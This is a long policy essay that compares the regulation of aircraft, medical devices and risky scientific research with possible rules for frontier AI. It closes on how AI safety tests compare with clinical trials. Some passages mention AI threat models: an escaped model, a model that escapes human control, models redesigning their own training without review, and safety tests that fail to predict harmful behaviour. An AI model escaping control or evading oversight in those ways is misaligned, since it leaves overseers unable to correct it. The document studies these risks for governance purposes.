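The FAA withdrew Boeing's delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates for each finished 737 MAX in 2019 and each finished 787 in 2022, and has since returned it. Officials tried to return the power in 2023, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a post on an airline blog.

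In January 2024 a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air. FAA inspectors had been issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX for four years, so the agency's final check had not prevented the fault. The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the agency had raised that limit to 47 by summer 2026.

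From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months the FAA (2026) reported that both were finding similar production quality, and on 20 July it returned responsibility for issuing all the certificates to Boeing. Regulators rarely get such a direct comparison between a firm's inspectors and their own. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing results, so the trial is weaker evidence of how they will behave once the comparison has stopped.

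The argument for delegation is mainly about staffing. According to View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for faults earlier in production. It also wants to approve new designs faster. In June 2026 it proposed bringing its requirements closer to Europe's (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*).

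### An artificial hip and its ancestors

Medical devices cleared as substantially equivalent to older ones raise a similar problem. In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, without requiring a clinical trial. In many patients, the joint's metal ball and cup shed particles of cobalt and chromium that damaged the surrounding tissue, and surgeons had to replace the joint.

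DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. British registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Such registries, which record every implant and repeat operation, exposed a problem that the American clearance process had missed.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the chain of comparisons behind the ASR XL hip back more than five decades through 95 devices. Surgeons had abandoned some of the early metal-on-metal hips in that chain because too many patients needed repeat surgery, but this did not disqualify them as a basis for comparison.

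A long chain of device comparisons can hide a large change even if each comparison is reasonable. If regulators can't detect a 2% drop in reliability from one device to the next, reliability could fall to 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of the original level after 20 steps. Metal-on-metal hips were also in the FDA's highest risk class, and could use the easier route only because of a transitional rule from 1976, which the FDA did not end for these hips until 2016.

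### Recalls and the dispute over counting them

*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA believed a device could cause serious harm or death. Of these, 80 (71%) involved devices cleared for their similarity to existing devices, 21 (19%) involved devices with full approval, and eight involved devices exempt from review. The study concluded that the FDA was using the easier similarity route for devices whose failure could kill patients.

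Critics replied that most devices take the easier route, clearance by similarity, so most recalls would involve it even if it were adequate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 12,200 clearances by similarity and 170 original full approvals in fiscal years 2003 to 2007. Dividing the recalls by those totals gives about 0.7 recalls per 100 cleared devices and 12 per 100 approved ones. This comparison is rough because the recalls and the totals cover different years, and regulators may have authorized the recalled devices much earlier. It is also unfair to full approval, because that route handles the riskiest devices.

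The lawyer Ralph Hall found that many serious recalls resulted from problems such as manufacturing faults, which a stricter review before sale might not have caught. So the 71% figure doesn't show that clearance by similarity is more dangerous than full approval, though it does show that dozens of devices that could kill had reached patients by the easier route. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that comparison with an older device could not establish safety and recommended a new system, but Congress kept the existing one.

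Patients can sue over devices cleared by similarity, because this clearance does not protect manufacturers from lawsuits as full approval does. Johnson & Johnson agreed in 2013 to pay about $2.5 billion to settle thousands of American claims over the ASR hip. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey to narrow the protection for approved devices. Courts would let a claim proceed if it revealed a risk that the FDA had not considered, which would give companies a reason to tell the agency about risks early.

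### Changes agreed in advance

Software that reads medical scans can improve whenever its maker retrains it on new data, but filing a new application for every significant update would be slow. In December 2022 Congress therefore let device makers agree on future changes with the FDA in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices two years later.

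The maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan lists the specific changes the maker intends to make and, for each one, sets out where the new data will come from, how the maker will retrain and test the software, what score the new version must reach, and how users will learn of the update. It also assesses the risks of the changes, separately and together. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. It must apply again for a significant change outside the plan, and it can't release a version that fails the agreed tests.

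For instance, a company whose software looks for strokes on brain scans might get permission to retrain it for another brand of scanner, provided the software still finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The company could not use the plan to start diagnosing tumours, because the device must keep its intended use. The law also prevents devices from drifting through a chain of comparisons, because a competitor that wants clearance by similarity must compare its device with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one its maker has since updated under a plan.

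### From aircraft and implants to AI models

The changed product rule relies on engineers to tell which parts of an aircraft a change affects. This was difficult with MCAS, and it is harder with an AI model. A new engine leaves the seats as they were, but further training adjusts the same weights that the model uses for everything else. Training that makes a model better at programming might also make it more willing to help an attacker. A regulator would therefore have little reason to accept old test results for the supposedly unchanged abilities of a new version.

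Change plans would suit narrow AI systems better than frontier models. The stroke software has one task and a clear measure of success. Developers of general-purpose models want each version to do things the last one couldn't, and they can't list all of those things in advance. A plan could still cover small updates. For example, a developer might skip a new review if the update used little extra training and did not raise the model's scores on agreed tests of dangerous skills. Each update should be compared with the last version the regulator fully examined, so that small increases can't add up unnoticed.

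Aviation regulators also require a company that modifies someone else's aircraft design to get its own approval, called a supplemental type certificate. An AI regulator could require the same of a business that retrains a powerful model and sells the result, but it would struggle to apply the rule to thousands of people who download published weights and alter them at home.

Any FAA-style agency for AI would probably depend on developers' staff for much of its technical knowledge, as the FAA depends on Boeing's. The MAX inquiries suggest some conditions for doing this safely. Employees who check a model for the agency should be able to contact the agency without going through their managers. The developer should have to hand over alarming test results even when no standard test requires them, and to report any change that undermines an earlier safety assessment. The agency would also need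 enough experts of its own to understand what developers tell it, which the FAA's office at Boeing may not have had.

### How flying became safe

Despite the 737 MAX crashes, aviation is one of the best examples of approval regulation working. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and credited certification with a major role in keeping it that low. At that time, only one passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in more than ten years. That run ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

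But approval alone can't explain most of the improvement. American officials have issued type certificates since 1927, so they had already been doing so for decades when the risk of flying fell sharply. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has estimated that a passenger's risk of being killed fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, navigation and training all helped, and so did the industry's habit of learning from accidents.

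In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates every airline accident. It has been independent of the Transportation Department since 1975 and has no power to make rules, so it can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) without judging its own work. Its investigators try to find causes, not assign blame, and American law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents immediately, and manufacturers must report some kinds of failure to the FAA. Pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was not deliberate.

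These lessons reach new aircraft partly through approval. After an accident, regulators can order repairs to existing aircraft and rewrite the standards for new designs. Before letting the MAX fly again in the United States in November 2020, the FAA required existing aircraft to have new software that compares both sensors and can't keep pushing the nose down. The FAA (2021) also published responses to the American and Indonesian accident investigators and to two of the review panels. This process is weaker when a manufacturer builds on an old certificate, because the modified design can avoid some of the standards that earlier accidents prompted.

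Learning from accidents means that at least one must happen first, and others may follow before the cause is fixed. The second 737 MAX crash happened while Boeing was still working on the fix for the first. If an AI system's first serious accident could kill millions of people, no regulator could accept learning from accidents. Near misses are a better source of lessons. The Lion Air crew who regained control the day before the first crash had discovered both the fault and the remedy, and a full report might have saved the next flight. An AI regulator could require developers to report near misses, but some disasters may happen without one.

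Some accidents are too severe to accept as a way of learning, so aviation has a stricter design rule that no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. The rule did not prevent MCAS from relying on one sensor, because Boeing had classed a false activation as hazardous at worst, a category below catastrophic. An AI developer would have to make the same kind of judgement about how severe its model's failures could be, with far less experience of how such systems fail.

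## Case histories of rules on scientific research

Much research never leads to a product, so governments and scientists can't control it by withholding permission to sell. They have instead attached conditions to public money, controlled the materials an experiment needs, licensed the buildings where it takes place, and relied on scientists to hold each other to a norm. Whether similar rules could work for AI depends largely on whether its developers need anything that a government or a profession can withhold.

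### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

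After a conference in June 1973, two scientists raised the issue in a public letter, and Berg then led a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, the committee recommended a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, an international meeting, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. The halt covered experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or would insert DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. Berg's committee couldn't punish anyone who ignored the halt. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

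The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, in California, with several lawyers and 16 journalists. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the meeting as "contentious and grueling". Most participants agreed that the work should resume under strict guidelines that matched safeguards to the estimated risk of each experiment.

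NIH turned this idea into detailed rules in 1976. It set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench (P1) to a sealed laboratory with filtered air (P4). It also set three levels of biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists could make up for less of one kind of containment with more of the other. To work with DNA from monkeys or humans, for example, they needed either a P4 laboratory with weakened bacteria or a P3 laboratory with the weakest grade of bacteria. The rules banned a few kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of altered organisms.

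At this point, public funding replaced professional norms as the means of control. A university that broke the rules could lose its NIH grants, but a company with no grants faced no such penalty. Most companies said they would comply anyway. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, several of which would have covered private laboratories, but passed none. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, however, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months, then passed an ordinance in 1977 that applied to every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded it. The ordinance evidently didn't drive biotechnology companies away, since many later settled in Cambridge.

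Compliance was good but not perfect. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco copied the rat insulin gene using a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the copies and started again. In 1980 Martin Cline, a Californian doctor, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without permission from the review board at home. NIH could punish an American for an experiment abroad only after it had taken place, and it punished Cline by withdrawing federal grants.

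NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s. By then laboratories had done a great deal of work without an accident, and researchers had tested some of the feared outcomes directly. In one test they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which hardly ever became infected. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only modest precautions or none. Recombinant DNA work caused no known illness in those years. Strict containment might explain the early record, but decades of similar work under much weaker precautions suggest that most of the experiments were never very dangerous.

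The surviving guidelines are still a condition of NIH grants. In August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed a broader policy that would also cover natural human pathogens and toxins, and would require each institution to submit a written assurance for NIH's approval every four years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) promises less bureaucracy for low-risk research. The proposed policy, like the current guidelines, would apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

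AI developers have a rough equivalent of physical containment, since they can test a model on computers with no internet connection. Some have also borrowed the idea of biosafety levels. Biological containment is harder to copy. Biologists could do useful work with a weak strain of *E. coli* because they wanted the DNA it carried, not its ability to survive. An AI developer usually wants the general competence that would make an escaped model dangerous.

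### Research on people

Rules on human subjects followed a long series of abuses. The judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg for experimenting on prisoners set out ten principles for such research in 1947, beginning with voluntary consent. Many American researchers thought the principles were meant only for Nazis. In 1963 doctors in Brooklyn injected 22 elderly patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the injections contained. At a state institution on Staten Island, researchers deliberately infected disabled children with hepatitis. In 1966 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher described 22 unethical studies in a leading medical journal, and the US Public Health Service began requiring committee review of the research it funded.

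Meanwhile, the Public Health Service was itself running one of the worst studies. From 1932 its doctors observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, while letting them believe they were receiving treatment. The doctors withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. A government panel reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue. The study ended only in 1972, after a news agency reported it. In 1974 Congress required institutions that received federal health research money to set up review boards.

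A board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution. It checks that a study's risks are as low as practicable and are reasonable given its benefits, and that volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to. The board can demand changes, refuse permission or stop a study that has begun. Universities have a strong reason to comply with the rules, because federal officials can suspend their federally funded research on people. Officials suspended almost all such research at Johns Hopkins University for several days in 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study.

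The burden of review is fairly easy to document. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues described a low-risk observational study at 43 clinics for military veterans, each of which needed approval from its local board. One board exempted the study, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too dangerous. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. Delay can also lead to deaths. Hospitals in Michigan used a simple checklist to cut infections from catheters by up to 66%, but in 2007 federal officials objected that the project had not gone through proper review. Data collection stopped until the officials relented a few months later.

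The harm that boards prevent is much harder to measure. In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards and found plenty of evidence that boards were inconsistent but hardly any on whether they protect volunteers. The Johns Hopkins volunteer died in a study that a board had approved. But nothing like Tuskegee has come to light in the United States since 1974, and boards probably deserve some of the credit, along with lawsuits, reporters and a change in what doctors consider acceptable.

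Regulators have tried to make review less burdensome without abolishing it. Since 2020, most federally funded studies conducted at more than one American site have needed approval from only one review board. In November 2026, NIH proposed a common standard for monitoring safety, according to *NIH proposes one safety-monitoring standard for all its clinical research* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). The standard would require a monitoring plan even for observational studies, but whether a study needed independent monitors would depend on its risk.

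This system does not cover some experiments by technology companies. In 2012 Facebook altered the posts that 689,003 users saw, to learn whether more cheerful or gloomier posts would affect their moods. Federal rules on human subjects cover federally funded research and trials of products that the FDA regulates, so they did not apply to this experiment. Two of the researchers had links to Cornell University, but Cornell's review board decided that it did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data.

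An AI company could easily set up a board to review its own experiments, but the board's members would face the same conflict of interest as the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. The company would not risk losing a grant by overruling the board. The board also could not get consent from everyone an escaped AI system might harm.

### Making pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 a Dutch team and an American team each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. *Headwinds and harm* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) traces the dispute over "gain-of-function" research to these experiments. Supporters said the work would help them spot dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared that it could lead to an accident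 or show others how to make a weapon. In January 2012 the researchers agreed to pause the work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

The US government stepped in after several accidents. In 2014 a federal laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on NIH's campus. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. The pause affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten.

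In December 2017, a new policy ended the pause and sent the riskiest proposals to a panel of government experts. The panel received only three projects in roughly its first four years. Either very few proposals were that risky, or the agencies that decided what to refer read the definition narrowly, as critics alleged. The policy also missed work that the government hadn't directly funded. In 2022, researchers at Boston University added the Omicron spike protein to an earlier strain of the COVID-19 virus, and the hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice. The university argued that it did not have to tell NIH beforehand because it had paid for the experiments itself.

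A 2024 policy covered more pathogens and gave researchers and universities more responsibility for identifying risky work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy within 120 days. NIH issued its first instructions to researchers two days after the order, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and in June it issued a notice on terminating or suspending projects.

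The United States Government (2026) took more than 14 months to issue the replacement, which came out on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research could cause serious harm to society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new species. This definition depends on what the experiment might produce, whereas earlier policies relied partly on lists of pathogens.

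Researchers must decide before applying for money whether their work meets the definition, and must attest to the answer in writing. If the work could produce one of the seven outcomes, a committee at the researcher's institution reviews it first, followed by a single national review body, which should normally reply within 90 days. The plan must include changes that prevent the banned result. If researchers unexpectedly find that an experiment may meet the definition of banned work, they must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The national body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project carries no such risk. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

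Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that the policy was scheduled to take effect in mid-November. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue their guidance and the review system exists, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. Some experts fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules find the wording vague. Wain-Hobson, who considers the policy excellent, challenges its critics to name one diagnostic, drug or vaccine that dangerous gain-of-function research has helped to develop. Nobody knows how many accidents the successive policies have prevented.

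The vagueness is partly unavoidable, because a rule based on outcomes requires scientists to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done. The policy's test for potential risk is whether experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and experts disagree about that. The problem would be worse for rules on AI experiments, because researchers know more about how mutations affect flu viruses than about which abilities will emerge from a training run.

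Privately funded research remains the largest gap in these rules. An institution that accepts federal life-science funds must also identify dangerous research supported by other funders and report it every year. A company with no federal funds is only "strongly encouraged" to take equivalent precautions, although failing to take them may count against it if it later applies for funds. The government acknowledges that stopping such research everywhere in the United States would require a new statute. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a rule tied to federal funding would miss most of their research unless the government also used its power as a customer.

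The policy also exempts most purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology without barring funds for it. The policy does cover a project that goes on to make a dangerous agent from a computational design. An AI program can be dangerous without becoming anything physical, so a control at this step has no exact counterpart in AI.

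### Keeping track of dangerous materials

Controls on materials can bind people who receive no public funding. *Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015) traces the American system to a mail order in May 1995. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to white supremacists, bought three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial supplier, using the letterhead of a nonexistent laboratory. The supplier's staff grew suspicious when he complained about slow delivery, and police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of a car. No law prevented anyone from buying the bacteria, and prosecutors could convict Harris only of wire fraud.

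A 1996 law led to a list of "select agents", dangerous pathogens and toxins that laboratories could send or receive only if they registered. Laboratories that already had these agents and didn't transfer them were exempt. In 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory with anthrax, but because of this exemption the government probably couldn't supply a complete one.

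Congress closed the gap in 2001 and 2002. Anyone who possesses a listed agent must now register, submit to inspection and give the government the names and fingerprints of staff who need access. The law bars several groups from access, including people with serious criminal convictions. By the end of 2012 the register covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people. The same rules apply to universities, companies and government laboratories.

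These controls made research more expensive, though the headline figures probably overstate the increase. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* describes a 2010 analysis, led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, which found that scientists published 17 papers on anthrax for every $1 million of funding before 2002 and only three afterwards. For Ebola, the cost per paper roughly doubled. Researchers complained about paperwork, and some said their work took twice as long. At one Army laboratory, the wait for access to high-containment facilities rose from about a month in 1998 to between six and nine months.

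But funding rose sharply after the anthrax attacks, and a sudden increase in funding usually produces fewer papers per dollar. Laboratories had to build new facilities and train newcomers, and some of the work was meant to produce vaccines rather than papers. The controls clearly took time and money, but they didn't shut the field down. Casman's team found that the total number of papers rose and that more scientists entered the field, although scientists also left it more quickly. Collaboration with foreign laboratories grew in Ebola research but shrank in part of the anthrax research.

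The benefits are uncertain here too. Vetting might have stopped Harris, but it is less clear that it would have stopped the 2001 attacks, which the FBI eventually blamed on Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorised access to anthrax. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove the FBI's case.

Scientists can also now make some pathogens without a sample. In 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA bought by mail for about $100,000. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the American list of controlled viruses covers synthetic DNA only when it amounts to a whole genome, so it leaves out shorter dangerous sequences. Regulation is therefore shifting to the companies that make DNA. Under a standard due to take effect on 13 October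 2026, they must screen for sequences with dangerous functions, even if those sequences don't resemble a listed pathogen. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

Rules for AI could control computing hardware in the way that research rules control dangerous pathogens. Frontier training depends on specialised chips, which few companies make and nobody can produce at home. But unlike plague bacteria, the chips are not dangerous in themselves, and many people need them for other purposes, such as weather forecasting and video services. A register of chips would show who was able to train a large model, but inspectors would still have to find out what the owners were doing. Like any rule on large training runs, it would also miss small experiments and models that need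 fewer chips.

Model weights are closer to a pathogen, because they are the dangerous thing itself. A government could require companies to register the most capable models, secure them and vet anyone with access to the files. But a company may not notice that somebody has copied a file, whereas a laboratory can detect a missing vial by counting its stock.

### What happened when public money stopped

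In 1998 James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Congress had banned federal funding for research that destroyed embryos, so Thomson used money from a biotechnology company. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing stem-cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. The policy did not restrict research funded privately or by states.

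In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) made an unusually careful attempt to measure the effect of such a rule. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the later papers that cited them, with separate counts for scientists in the United States and elsewhere. American output might have lagged for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as the growth of science in Asia, so they made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that was also discovered in 1998 but that the policy didn't affect.

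In simplified form, the calculation is

R = (growth in US stem-cell papers ÷ growth in foreign stem-cell papers) / (growth in US RNA papers ÷ growth in foreign RNA papers).

If stem-cell papers doubled in the United States and quadrupled abroad, while papers on RNA interference tripled in both places, R would be (2/4)/(3/3) = 0.5, meaning that American stem-cell research was at half the level one would otherwise expect. The actual study used a regression that also adjusted for each paper's age and differences in how often scientists cited it.

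American output was 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall then narrowed to an average of 29% between 2004 and 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable. The 25 leading research universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions did not. The shortfall was also much smaller for papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues than for papers by Americans alone.

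Money explains much of this pattern. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept the restricted work physically separate from federally funded work, which less wealthy universities couldn't easily do. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in November 2004, but Furman and colleagues note that little state money had arrived when the recovery began. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the restrictions increased total funding by prompting states, companies and charities to contribute.

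The study can't separate the policy's effect from that of the uncertainty before it. Output had already fallen in 2001, and because papers usually appear at least six months after a project starts, a decision made that August can't explain much of the drop. Scientists may have avoided the field after the 2000 election because they expected restrictions. The result also depends on the benchmark, since Furman and colleagues found a significant American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003 when they used research on other kinds of stem cell for comparison. They consider that benchmark less reliable because scientists could easily switch between the two.

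President Obama lifted the main restriction in 2009, but the government still uses the same method. In January 2026 it barred NIH-funded scientists from using fetal tissue from abortions, which only 77 NIH projects had used in 2024, according to The Independent's *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research*. The next day NIH (2026) asked whether newer techniques could replace embryonic stem cells. It also stopped reviewing new stem-cell lines for its list of 503 approved ones, and the main professional society for stem-cell research has urged it to resume, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026).

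Britain regulates the same field by licensing. Since 1990, anyone doing research on human embryos in Britain has needed a licence for the project and the premises, whether the funding is public or private, and working without one is a crime. Nobody may keep an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. British scientists were nevertheless among the leaders in stem-cell research. A country can evidently apply a strict rule to private laboratories without losing its place in the field, at least if the rule tells scientists clearly what they may do. For AI, large datacentres would be the natural premises to license, though a company can rent computers in several countries at once.

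### Secret physics and published codes

Controls on money, materials and premises matter less when the danger is in an idea. Physicists began withholding ideas about nuclear fission before any government required it. In 1940 American journals started to hold back papers on uranium at the request of a committee of scientists. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

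The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. The law's main test came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together largely from public sources. A judge blocked publication for six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, so higher courts never decided whether the law was constitutional.

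Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949, partly because spies had supplied the American design. It may still have slowed other countries by making them repeat expensive work. The difficulty of making bomb material also strongly reinforced nuclear secrecy. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are very hard to make, so someone who read Morland's article still couldn't build a bomb at home.

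Cryptography, the science of codes, had no such bottleneck. In the 1970s academics invented methods that let strangers communicate secretly, which threatened the National Security Agency's (NSA) ability to read foreign messages. An NSA employee warned a professional society in 1977 that publishing such work might violate export law, and many cryptographers later agreed to send papers to the agency for voluntary review. The government also classed encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. After Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program spread abroad over the internet in 1991, the federal government investigated him for three years without charging him. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan.

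Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department said he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal trial judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which is the kind of restriction American courts distrust most. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, so the panel's ruling no longer counted as precedent. The government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place.

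*Bernstein* is therefore weaker authority than people often suppose, although another appeals court also held in 2000 that the US Constitution protects source code. In 2001 a third court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected films, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The *Bernstein* panel had relied on programmers' use of source code to exchange ideas, and it left open the status of code that only machines can read. People don't write a model's weights line by line and can't read them as an argument, which supports Mark and Scher's view that weights would get less protection than research papers.

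Free speech law limits government control of publication more than control of experiments. Officials may forbid a biologist to grow a virus without a licence, but would struggle to stop them from publishing a theory about it. Officials have more power to restrict publication when the government funds the research or owns the information. Under a 1985 directive from President Reagan, the government should generally leave the results of federally funded basic research unrestricted, but should classify them when national security requires control. Frontier AI developers already keep many of their methods secret from competitors, but they do so for profit, so a company may still publish a dangerous idea, or an employee may take it to a new employer.

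### Asilomar as a model for AI

Scientific research can be controlled, at least in the short run. Scientists stopped recombinant DNA experiments when their colleagues asked them to, and American stem-cell output fell by more than half when the government only limited its own funding. A rule can have an effect even when somebody breaks it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui defied a wide scientific consensus and announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no other scientist has since publicly claimed to have done the same.

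The claim is stronger over a longer period, because scientists find other money or move the work. How much that matters depends on the danger. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 1% chance of a disastrous accident every year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6% a year, and closing six laboratories reduces it to 3.9%. But if the six move abroad and are equally careful there, the risk doesn't fall. Partial control also does little if the danger comes from a discovery that somebody needs to make only once, although a delay of a few years could give others time to prepare a defence.

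It would be a mistake to assume that Asilomar's approach would work for frontier AI, because the conditions were different. The experiments were few and easy to define, and most of the scientists who could do them knew each other and depended on public funders. Little money was at stake, since Genentech, the first big company in the field, wasn't founded until 1976. The organisers deliberately left aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings, which made agreement much easier. Scientists could also use bacteria and mice to test cheaply whether their fears were justified. Frontier AI developers have billions of dollars invested and compete with each other, and they can't yet run a comparable test of whether a more capable model would escape human control.

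Parts of the Asilomar approach could still be useful. The pause covered named experiments instead of a whole science, and scientists knew when they would meet to reconsider it. The rules that followed began strict and loosened as evidence accumulated. AI developers could agree to something similar for a particular kind of experiment, such as letting a model redesign its own training without human review. But a developer that expected to gain billions by breaking the agreement would be much more tempted than any biologist was in 1974. A government would need a law to bind that developer, and the law would have to apply whoever pays for the research, as Britain's embryo licensing rules and the American register of dangerous pathogens do.

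## Safety tests of AI models compared with clinical trials

A law requiring AI developers to get permission to train or release a model would need a standard of evidence. In medicine, that standard is the clinical trial. Developers already test each frontier model heavily, and in 2026 outside evaluators examined several safety claims based on those tests. The tests were fairly good at measuring a model's capabilities but poor at predicting how it would behave when it had a chance to cause serious harm.

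### What a trial provides

Before a trial starts, investigators define the harms they will count. They give some patients the drug and others a placebo or the usual treatment, so that they can tell side effects from illnesses the patients would have had anyway. They record each patient's age and health, which helps doctors judge whether the results apply to other people. In many trials neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the drug, because expectations affect what people report. Only the people need this precaution, since a molecule acts on the liver the same way during a trial as after approval.

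Testers can define an AI model's ordinary failures, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, almost as clearly. But the score depends on the design of the test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned in November 2026 that results can change when a question is multiple-choice instead of open-ended, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company also warned that a model may respond well to a user's first message but badly by the fifth.

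Researchers can also use comparison groups, giving some volunteers a model and others only a search engine, then comparing how far each group gets with steps towards a dangerous task. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says such "uplift" trials gave concerning results in biology. These trials are close to clinical trials, but they measure how much a model helps a person, not what a model might do by itself.

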